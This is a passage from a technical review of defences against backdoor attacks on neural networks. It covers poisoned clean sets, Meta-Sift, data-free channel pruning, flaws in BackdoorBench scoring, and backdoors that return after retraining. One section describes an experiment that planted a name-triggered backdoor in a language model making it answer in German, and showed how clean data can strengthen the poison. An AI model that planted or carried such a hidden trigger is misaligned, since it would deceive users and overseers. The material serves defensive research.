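A poisoned clean set does the most damage when some of its images carry the trigger and the attacker's label, because every pass over them teaches the network the backdoor again. This is most likely when the defender takes the clean set from the same source as the training data, since the attacker may have poisoned that source. Poison from an unrelated attack could plant a new backdoor, but it wouldn't reinforce the old one.

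A few wrong labels seem to matter less. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) retrained backdoored CIFAR-10 models on labels the models themselves had supplied. The models' clean accuracy averaged 92.7%, so roughly 7% of those labels must have been wrong. The repaired models still reached 90.5%, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.8%. However, the models already made these mistakes before retraining, so a careless annotator's errors could do more harm.

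The best evidence on how the clean set's match with the training data affects these defences comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*. They ran seven defences, including plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning, with different clean sets of the same size. One set came from the model's own training images, with all the poisoned images removed. The others were held-out images from the same dataset, images from a generative model, images with altered brightness and, for CIFAR-10, shrunken ImageNet photographs.

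The model's own training images preserved clean accuracy best, and the generated, brightened and external images lowered it considerably. Fine-tuning methods lost more accuracy than pruning methods, which change fewer weights. But the training images were sometimes worse at removing the backdoor. For example, plain fine-tuning was less effective against the Blended attack with those images than with unseen ones. Wei and colleagues think unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point, which is also probably why high learning rates help.

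### How little poison it takes

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how poison in the clean set affects defences. The tests used a traffic sign classifier with a BadNets backdoor, which had an ASR of 97.4%, and a clean set of 1,000 images. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to 18.8% when the set was clean, but only to 62.7% when it contained 30 poisoned images. I-BAU was more fragile. It reduced the ASR to 12.6% with a clean set, but only to 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 images were poisoned.

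Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive than Neural Cleanse because it adds its reconstructed pattern to fewer images, so poisoned images outweigh the repair more easily. They didn't test plain fine-tuning, which has no step to counter the trigger and would probably do no better.

They also hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies to look for poisoned images. Each person checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. When the attack changed both the image and its label, the checkers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images. When it changed only the image, as clean-label attacks do, they missed more than 86%, barely better than guessing. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

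At those rates, if an attack changes labels, about 11 of the roughly 830 images a checker accepts would be poisoned. That is 1.3%, more than the 0.8% that broke I-BAU. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different datasets and a 10% poisoning rate is high. If only 1% of the images were poisoned, the checker would accept about one of them. People might also do better on larger photographs, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

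### How Meta-Sift works

Meta-Sift, the remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, extracts a small clean subset from a partly poisoned dataset. It relies on the idea that a network trained only on the clean images will do badly on the poisoned ones, which have false labels or altered features. The method therefore looks for the split of the dataset $D$ that gives the highest loss on the part left out of training:

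$$\max_{B}\sum_{z\in D\setminus B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)$$

Here $B$ is the part that should be clean, and $\theta^*(B)$ are the weights of a network trained on it. $B$ must contain most of the dataset, with the same number of images from each class. Without the size requirement, the method could put only a few images in $B$ and get a high loss on everything else.

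Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. A classifier first trains on the whole dataset for one epoch. A second, very small network then converts each image's loss into a weight. For each batch, the algorithm makes a trial update of the classifier, adjusts the small network to increase the loss on images with low weights, and then makes the actual update to the classifier with the new weights.

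Meta-Sift trains five such pairs of networks. Each pair scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, on the theory that clean images keep a high score after slight changes. The algorithm then averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring images in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift's selections of 1,000 images contained no poison in any of 12 attack settings. Five older methods for finding outliers often did worse than picking images at random. I-BAU worked as well with Meta-Sift's selection as with a truly clean set, with an attack success rate of 10.7% on the traffic sign classifier.

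The method assumes that most images in each class are clean. It still worked on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the target class was poisoned. At 50% it failed, picking about half as many poisoned BadNets images as random selection would. It also can't extract a very large set. For Narcissus on traffic signs, precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset.

Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat their own method, Meta-Sift, by adding noise that made poisoned images look clean to either an ordinary classifier or Meta-Sift's networks. None of the 1,000 images Meta-Sift selected were poisoned. This was a fair test for BadNets, which still had an ASR of around 90% with the noise, but not for Narcissus. The noise cut the ASR of Narcissus from 100% to below 10%, so an attacker would have no reason to add it.

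### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding more clean examples to a clean set that contains some poison may not weaken the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where dilution makes the poison stronger.

In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

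Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine two things, the name and the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists without the name rule out the task. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is 1 if the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration ($a=50$, $c=1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching examples. Unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. They treat this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why, in some runs, a large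 enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

They also tested a small image classifier on MNIST. The poison was 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, alongside correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. After training on these, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. But the network almost always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the extra data. So the clean data here spread an existing backdoor to more classes instead of creating one.

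These experiments differ greatly from fine-tuning defences. In all of them, the clean data was present while the model learned the backdoor, whereas a defender adds it after the model has learned the trigger. Ordinary image poisoning also mixes a few poisoned images with many clean ones from the start, so the network has already been trained on the contrast that was missing from the language model's data. The language experiments trained small add-on weights in two fairly small models, and the German backdoor didn't appear with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm.

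The closest parallel is a contaminated clean set, where adding more clean images might not dilute the poison as expected. Nobody has shown this for a backdoored classifier, and the effect took about 500 poisoned examples in Qwen3-8B, which a checker is unlikely to miss. The finding matters more to someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone, because the batch may look harmless until it is combined with other data.

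### Sorting the poisoned training data

A defender who has the training data can try to extract a clean set from it with simpler rules than Meta-Sift's. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, run the suspect model over its own training data and keep the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in total. Because triggers often cause unusually strong activations, they use these images to cap the activations in each layer. They then fine-tune only the last layer.

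The assumption that images with low loss are clean replaces the trusted set. This assumption is weak because a backdoored model has also learned the poisoned images and should have a low loss on them too. Anti-Backdoor Learning, an earlier defence, instead treats the images with the lowest loss early in training as poisoned.

PAD-FT still cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 6.6% at 10% poisoning, but clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.3%. Across all six CIFAR-10 cases, clean accuracy fell by between 4 and 13 points. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the selected images were poisoned. The limit on activations could account for much of the drop in ASR, since it alone brought the ASR down to 28.1%.

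*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* uses loss more carefully, but it trains a new model instead of repairing an existing one. The network starts by learning from ten trusted images per class with their labels, and from all the other images without labels. The method then gradually moves the images with the lowest loss into the trusted pool. Low loss is a better sign that an image is clean here, because the network has had little training on the attacker's false labels.

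Some clean images are hard to classify and have a high loss too. To separate these from poisoned images, the method trains a temporary copy of the network on the whole dataset for one epoch. Triggers are easy to learn, so the loss on poisoned images drops quickly, and the method adds the images whose loss drops least to the trusted pool. The method needs 100 trusted images for CIFAR-10 and relies on the assumption that triggers are easier to learn than difficult clean images.

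Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 1.1% and clean accuracy was 93.3%, about one point below an undefended model. The method tolerated up to three poisoned images among the trusted ones. With four, the ASR of the Blended attack was 99.9%.

### Unlabelled images

Someone who has only downloaded the model can't sort its training data, but may have plenty of unlabelled images. Pang and colleagues copy the suspect model and replace some of the copy's weights with random numbers, about 1% in the early layers and up to 27% in the later ones, where they found that randomising weights weakened the backdoor and did less harm to accuracy on clean images. They then train the copy to match the original model's class probabilities on the unlabelled images.

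This method uses the suspect model's predictions in place of labels. Those predictions should be good as long as no image activates the backdoor, so the images must still be free of the trigger. If an image contains the trigger, the suspect model outputs the attacker's chosen label and the copy learns it.

With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the average ASR over six attacks fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. Plain fine-tuning with labels left an average ASR of 21.3%, mostly because it failed against the Label-Consistent attack. It did better than the unlabelled method against WaNet, though, with an ASR of 1.0% compared with 9.9%.

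### Images from elsewhere

Pang and colleagues also repaired the CIFAR-10 models with images from other datasets, including one of their own, Tiny-ImageNet++, which has 20,000 images in 1,000 classes. The table shows their results as percentages.

| Images used | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 97.2 | 92.7 | 100 (Blended) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 91.6 | 9.9 (WaNet) |
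| GTSRB traffic signs | 18.0 | 82.6 | 83.9 (WaNet) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.3 | 91.1 | 61.8 (Blended) |
| Tiny-ImageNet++ | 9.7 | 92.0 | 22.6 (WaNet) |

This assumes that the teacher's outputs are informative even for kinds of images it was not trained on. A traffic sign belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but the probabilities the teacher assigns it still carry some information about how the model responds to shapes and colours. With the total fixed at 2,000 images, the attack success rate tended to fall as the images covered more classes.

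More images didn't always help, however. For Blended, WaNet and SIG (a clean-label attack with a faint striped trigger), the ASR rose as the researchers added images from the two ImageNet collections. They suspect that some of these pictures contain light noise resembling the triggers. If so, unpoisoned images can partly activate a backdoor.

Tests by Wei and colleagues showed that generated images have the same problem with accuracy. Using them also requires trust in the generator, which could reproduce the trigger if it learned from the same poisoned source as the classifier. Wei and colleagues propose reducing the mismatch by learning a transformation that makes the available images look more like the training data. The suspect model guides this learning, so this method too depends on that model behaving normally on clean images.

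### No data at all

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, examine only the model's weights. A small trigger has to change the model's answer completely, so they expect the channels that detect it to be unusually sensitive to changes in the input. They measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in input that caused it.

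The exact value for each channel is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, it is

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ are the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch its input. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the method only has to compare the channels' own weights. It deletes any channel whose value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. If the average is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.2 and $u$ is 3, it deletes every channel above 1.6.

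The method uses no data or training and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%.

But the method depends on the assumption that backdoor channels are outliers, and on the choice of $u$. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny-ImageNet, and found that the best value for the VGG-16 network was about 9, which didn't work for other networks. A defender without data can't measure clean accuracy to check whether the chosen value has ruined the model. As with FT-SAM, an attacker could also try to keep the backdoor's weights small.

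*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for at least some training methods, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. This means no rule based on the weights alone can find every such backdoor.

### The circularity

To certify data as clean, a method needs either data the defender already trusts or an assumption about the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without some assumption about the structure of the training data, poison is indistinguishable from natural features, so better engineering can't remove this requirement. For example, if nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, a network may learn that water means "boat". A defender can't tell from the data alone that this association is innocent but one with a yellow square added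 by an attacker is malicious. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports patterns that work like triggers in models trained on clean data.

One option is to rely on an assumption that an attacker can't easily break. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and use this to derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees. An attacker could use a weaker trigger, but it would presumably also work less often. Meta-Sift's assumption is also hard to break, because an attacker would have to poison half of a class, which is difficult in a large dataset.

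Another response is to keep the trusted set small enough for one person to vouch for. Adaptive splitting needs 100 images for CIFAR-10, which a defender could photograph and label in a day. It even worked when it started from 100 ImageNet images, with attack success rates between 2.4% and 3.5% across four attacks. The method only helps people who train their own models, not those who download them.

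Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it on images that are independent of the attacker, even if nobody has certified them clean. A trigger such as a particular patch or warp is very unlikely to appear by chance in photographs the defender takes. This defence relies on an assumption about which data the attacker could reach, which is easier to check than an assumption about what poisoned data looks like. The assumption fails if the defender scrapes images from websites where the attacker could also post. Even unpoisoned photographs may differ enough from the training data to reduce the model's accuracy somewhat.

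## Results across attacks, models and datasets

Even with good clean data, a defence that removes one backdoor can leave another in place. Researchers usually test a new method against a handful of attacks, on models they trained themselves, so it is hard to tell how well a good result generalises. A few large studies compare many defences under the same rules, and in most of them some attacks are much harder to remove than others. Success can also depend on details that papers rarely discuss, such as the training schedule of the backdoored model.

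### Patterns in BackdoorBench

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, with five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Three of their four networks are convolutional, and the fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Wu and colleagues report 11,492 attack-defence pairs, about three quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations.

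With 5% poisoning and PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, most defences lowered the attack success rate (ASR) without a large loss of clean accuracy. Most handled BadNets easily, but Blended was hard to defend against on all four datasets. Most defences also scored much worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

Even when a defence lowered the ASR, the model often still misclassified triggered images. The share assigned to a wrong class other than the attacker's target was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny-ImageNet (200). It makes sense that this share rose with the number of classes, because a model with more classes has more ways to be wrong.

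Results also changed with the poisoning rate, and a higher rate did not always help the attacker. After plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation or Neural Cleanse, the ASR tended to rise and then fall sharply as the rate increased. Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to pick out poisoned training images by their low early loss. With the Label-Consistent attack, the 500 images it isolated were all clean at 5% poisoning but all poisoned at 10%.

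Before any defence was applied, SSBA, WaNet and BPP (an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image) were generally weaker on VGG19-BN than on networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. A low ASR after a defence on VGG19-BN is therefore less convincing evidence that the defence worked, because the backdoor may already have been weak.

### What the combined score hides

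Written as a formula, BackdoorBench's combined score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), is:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1\right]$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy, and each "max" counts a rise as zero. The table gives the score for five hypothetical defences.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | DER | DER without clipping |
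|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% → 4% | 92% → 90% | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| B | 99% → 4% | 92% → 92% | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| C | 99% → 4% | 90% → 93% | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| D | 99% → 29% | 92% → 92% | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| E | 99% → 0% | 92% → 10% | 0.585 | 0.585 |

Defence E destroys the model's accuracy but still scores above 0.5, the score for doing nothing, because DER weights ASR and accuracy equally. Defence D scores 0.85 even though the trigger still works nearly a third of the time.

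The clipping gives B and C the same score, although C's model improved by three points. It also distorts averages. If a defence loses two points of accuracy on one attack and gains two on another, its average accuracy is unchanged, but its average DER reflects only the loss. This matters on CIFAR-10, where gains aren't rare and cluster on three of BackdoorBench's attacks, for a reason unrelated to backdoors.

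### Larger images, transformers and clean-label triggers

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from small images. Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and about 20% on ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (55% of papers from AI conferences and 67% of papers from security conferences). Abad and colleagues complain in their introduction that researchers almost never test against such attackers, which doesn't fit their count, although a paper can consider an adaptive attacker without building a strong one.

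Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments, testing 16 defences against five attacks on four networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus runs without any attack. Only a few of the defences fine-tune a trained model. The table gives ASR and clean accuracy in per cent at 5% poisoning, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100: ASR / accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR / accuracy |
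|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | After training | 20.5 / 61.8 | 50.0 / 0.1 |
| I-BAU | After training | 25.9 / 38.6 | 4.4 / 1.7 |
| PDB (plants a harmless backdoor of its own) | During training | 22.0 / 62.2 | No result |
| Trap and Replace (confines the backdoor to a replaceable part) | During training | 17.9 / 53.3 | 11.0 / 14.4 |
| Meta-Sift | Before training | 47.5 / 12.2 | 0.5 / 71.1 |

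Neural Attention Distillation was among the best methods on CIFAR-100, but it reduced the accuracy of ImageNet models to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. I-BAU's low attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet-1K does not show that the defence worked either, because the model could no longer classify most images correctly and had lost almost all its accuracy.

These collapses probably have more to do with the settings than with the methods. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the defaults in its official code. They argue that this is the only fair and realistic choice, but admit that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Schneider and colleagues used settings tuned for ImageNet-1K and had the opposite problem, with distillation leaving most of their universal backdoor in place. Neither approach has yet given a good result on this dataset.

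Only Meta-Sift worked well on ImageNet-1K, with an ASR near zero and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%, depending on the network. It needs the training data, so it is little help to someone who has downloaded a model. Oddly, Meta-Sift severely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100. The difference may be because the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, which would let them keep their accuracy after training on a small sifted subset, but this is a guess.

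Vision transformers were often harder to defend than convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the ASR to about 7% on the convolutional DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences preserved accuracy on the convolutional networks but reduced it on the transformer. With Meta-Sift on ImageNet-1K, however, the transformer had the best accuracy of the four models.

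The defences also performed poorly against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-100, those that lowered its ASR the most also reduced accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the most usable compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and accuracy of about 53%. In a separate test, three detection methods, including Neural Cleanse, failed to detect successful Narcissus backdoors.

This finding about clean-label triggers comes from CIFAR-100 alone. On MNIST and ImageNet-1K, Narcissus had an ASR below 2% with no defence, so there was no effective backdoor to remove. The researchers couldn't poison enough images on ImageNet-1K, because a clean-label attack can poison only images from the target class, about 0.1% of that dataset.

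### What a defence does to a clean model

If accuracy falls by two points after a defence, the loss may come from removing the backdoor, or the defence may have the same effect on any model. To distinguish these, Xu and colleagues (*TARE*, October 2026) applied the same defence to each backdoored model and to a matching model that had never been poisoned.

Each twin had the same network, random seed and training schedule as the backdoored model. The twins' training data included some poisoned images because BackdoorBench doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero. Most had ten among 50,000 images, and the researchers accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. For Blended, ten poisoned images gave the twin an ASR of 13%, so they used one. When they bypassed the software's limit and trained twins with no poisoned images, the measured performance losses changed by at most 0.35 points.

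The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for BadNets on CIFAR-10. The average includes only runs in which the defence reduced the ASR to 5% or less. Every method did so in all 11 runs except Neural Cleanse, which did so in 8 of 11.

| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
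| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

All seven defences reduced accuracy on a model that had no backdoor. Shared Adversarial Unlearning and I-BAU reduced it more on this clean model than on the backdoored one. Fine-Pruning appeared to improve the backdoored model slightly, but lowered the clean model's accuracy by about a point. Xu and colleagues also ran Anti-Backdoor Learning, a training-stage defence, which lowered the clean model's accuracy by 33 points because it found no poisoned images and unlearned clean ones instead.

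The backdoored models started about two points less accurate than their clean twins, so they had less accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues therefore rightly do not subtract the right-hand column from the left to estimate the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. To see what a lower start does by itself, they weakened clean models by giving some images wrong labels or by training on less data. Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning largely repaired the damage from wrong labels but not the damage from missing data. A correction for the lower start would therefore depend on which kind of damage poisoning resembles, and nobody knows that well enough to calculate it.

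Abad and colleagues found much larger accuracy losses on CIFAR-100. Their models averaged 79.9% accuracy with no attack or defence. Neural Attention Distillation lowered the average for unattacked models to 68.3%, and I-BAU lowered it to 39.6%, again with default settings.

### Accuracy gains from an unfinished training run

For WaNet, plain fine-tuning raised the twins' accuracy by two points. Xu and colleagues traced this apparent benefit to a few lines in BackdoorBench's configuration files.

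Training usually ends with a period of low learning rates, which lets the weights settle and improves accuracy. Most attacks in BackdoorBench lower the rate smoothly over 100 epochs. WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware lower it in steps, but the first step is set for epoch 100, when the run is already over. In the attacks' original code, these steps fall within runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the runs but kept the steps, so the three backdoored models finish training without a period of low learning rates.

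To check this, the researchers swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the average clean accuracy of the twins.

| Attack set-up | Learning rate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Never falls | 91.50% | 93.49% |
| WaNet, swapped | Falls smoothly | 94.18% | 93.67% |
| BadNets, as supplied | Falls smoothly | 93.71% | 93.58% |
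| BadNets, swapped | Never falls | 91.09% | 93.38% |

Fine-tuning brings the twin to about 93.5% accuracy regardless of where it starts, so a half-trained model gains accuracy and a fully trained one loses it. This pattern held in 131 of 132 cases across plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation. It also appeared on CIFAR-100, on VGG19-BN, and in a second software toolkit when the researchers shortened the training run in the same way.

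The accuracy gain is real for anyone who owns such a model, but it isn't evidence that a backdoor can be removed without losing accuracy. DER partly conceals the problem because it clips accuracy gains to zero. Xu and colleagues calculated DER from BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 results for five defences. Clipping hid an accuracy gain in 13 of 15 results for the three attacks whose models were half-trained, and in none of the 25 results for five attacks whose models were trained on a complete schedule.

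The artefact also affected at least two published claims. One is the slight rise in average clean accuracy that Lin and colleagues reported for TSBD. When Xu and colleagues re-ran TSBD on WaNet with its original code, they reproduced the gain with the supplied schedule but not with the corrected one. A never-poisoned twin gained 1.11 points from TSBD with the supplied schedule and lost 2.59 with the corrected one. TSBD's average gain becomes a loss when the half-trained attacks are left out.

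The same happened with CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense, whose paper reports a 3.4% accuracy gain on WaNet. Its twin gained 2.43 points with the supplied schedule and lost 0.41 points with the fixed one. The effect on the literature seems limited, however. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers in full and found only these two in which a claim of no accuracy loss clearly depended on the three attacks. In both cases the doubt is about the accuracy claim, not about whether the method removes backdoors.

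### Why BadNets goes and Blended stays

The differences between attacks are much larger than any of these differences in accuracy. At 10% poisoning, plain fine-tuning, Neural Attention Distillation and Fine-Pruning each left BadNets with an ASR of 5% or less in all 11 of Xu and colleagues' runs with BackdoorBench. They then ran the same three defences on 23 models with other backdoors, and only one of the 69 attempts met that threshold. These backdoors were Blended, LF, FTrojanNN (a faint pattern in the image's frequencies) and Refool (a trigger that looks like a reflection).

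A defence could miss the 5% threshold and still greatly weaken the backdoor. Over eight runs against Blended, the average ASR was 13.0% after Fine-Pruning, compared with 87.5% after plain fine-tuning and 67.6% after Neural Attention Distillation.

The trigger's faintness and coverage can't fully explain these results. BadNets uses a small visible patch, while the other four attacks spread a faint trigger over the whole image. But WaNet's warp is also faint and covers the whole image, and the three defences cleared it in 33 of 33 cases with the fixed schedule.

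BadNets can also be hard to remove. The same defences cleared it in only 15 of 33 cases when the attacker never lowered the learning rate during training. In the researchers' own set-up, which trained backdoored models for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, fine-tuning with BackdoorBench's settings left an average ASR of 36.9%. The same defence left 1.5% in BackdoorBench's set-up, which trains for 100 epochs at 0.01. Three models built in the researchers' set-up with BackdoorBench's full training recipe ended at 2.0%, and three that used only its lower learning rate ended at 13.2%. The attacker's training recipe clearly affects how well fine-tuning removes the backdoor, but these tests don't isolate which part is responsible.

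The Blended result contradicts the 2023 finding by Min and colleagues, who removed this backdoor at the same poisoning rate with plain fine-tuning. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since all eight runs failed and earlier benchmarks by Wei and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues gave similar results. Architecture is also an unlikely explanation, because the two networks are similar. A shortage of clean data doesn't explain the failure either, because BackdoorBench gives the defender 2,500 images and Min and colleagues had 1,000.

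Three other differences look more promising:

- **The clean images.** BackdoorBench takes them from the model's training data, which Wei and colleagues found less effective against Blended than unseen images, the kind that Min and colleagues used.
- **The defender's learning rate.** Min and colleagues tried three rates, while BackdoorBench uses a fixed rate of 0.01, which took only 0.2 points from Blended's clean twin. Such gentle training may not move the weights far enough.
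- **The attacker's training.** Min and colleagues trained their own backdoored models. For BadNets, a change of recipe was enough to turn success into failure, and the same could be true of Blended. The strength of the overlay could also have differed.

The clean images and the learning rate seem the most likely causes, because both affect how far fine-tuning moves the weights. This would also fit Wu and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning changes a model little if it already fits the clean set. BadNets models started about two points less accurate than their twins, so they had more left to learn. However, this explanation doesn't account for why the defences cleared fewer of the BadNets models with the unfinished schedule, which had even more left to learn. Settling the question would require testing one set of Blended models while changing one of these factors at a time.

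### Which rankings carry over

The ranking of attacks by how hard they are to remove is fairly consistent across datasets and studies. Blended is harder to remove than BadNets on all four BackdoorBench datasets and in the later runs by Xu and colleagues. Min and colleagues' results are the main exception. A given defence can still fail against BadNets, even though it is the easier of the two to remove.

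The ranking of defences by DER is also fairly stable within a single attack. Every defence starts from the same backdoored model, so a badly trained model affects all their scores. When Xu and colleagues fixed WaNet's schedule, only three of 28 pairs of defences changed order, and none of those three differences had been consistent from run to run under the original schedule. Comparisons of accuracy loss between attacks are much less reliable, because part of the difference may come from the schedule.

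BackdoorBench's public leaderboard gives one run per combination, so its rankings may not hold if the tests are repeated. In three of 11 attempts with the supplied WaNet set-up, the attack only partly worked, with an ASR between 37% and 75% before any defence. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets test ten times on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them.

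A ranking by accuracy loss can be misleading, because the methods that do the least harm to a clean model may also remove the backdoor least often. Xu and colleagues ranked the methods by this harm, averaged over several attacks. From least to most harmful, they are plain fine-tuning (0), Neural Attention Distillation (0), Fine-Pruning (0), Neural Cleanse (3), Shared Adversarial Unlearning (4), Adversarial Neuron Pruning (6) and I-BAU (5). The numbers in parentheses show in how many of eight runs against Blended each method removed the backdoor. Adversarial Neuron Pruning's six successes overstate its performance, because BackdoorBench uses the ASR to choose its pruning threshold.

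The best choice also depends on how likely the model is to have a backdoor. If that probability is $p$, the expected accuracy loss is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

where the two costs are the losses on a clean and a backdoored model. Using the BadNets figures, at $p = 0.1$ plain fine-tuning loses about 0.2 points and Fine-Pruning about 0.9. At $p = 1$, plain fine-tuning loses 1.0 point and Fine-Pruning gains 0.2. They break even at about 43%. Benchmarks report only the case where $p$ is 1, although most people who download a model would put the probability far lower. This reversal is solid only for BadNets. On WaNet the two methods were too close to separate, and on Blended the comparison is pointless because neither cleared the backdoor.

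Rankings from small images don't carry over to ImageNet-1K. With default settings, Neural Attention Distillation was one of the best methods on small images but produced a useless model on ImageNet-1K, while Meta-Sift went from nearly the worst accuracy to the only good result. PDB did about as well as distillation on CIFAR-100 but didn't finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K.

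## Whether a removed backdoor can return

A defence that brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero may have erased the backdoor, leaving a network that behaves as if it had never had one. It may instead have suppressed the backdoor, so that a little training on poisoned data brings it back far faster than a clean network would learn it. A slightly altered trigger may also still activate the backdoor, whether or not the backdoor is suppressed in this sense. ASR can't distinguish these outcomes because it only measures how the network responds to the original trigger.

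### Relearning

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for suppression by briefly training defended models on mostly clean images. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 images, at most ten of them poisoned. They gave the same training to a control network that had never had a backdoor. Any network will learn a trigger from enough poisoned examples, so they used few enough to leave the control mostly unaffected.

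They also tested "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains the model on triggered images with correct labels. The table gives the ASR (%) for ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning. The first column of numbers is the average over the four attacks before relearning, and the others show each attack after it. BTI-DBF is a newer trigger inversion method, and path-aware minimisation is the researchers' own remedy.

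| Model | Average before | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Label-Consistent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
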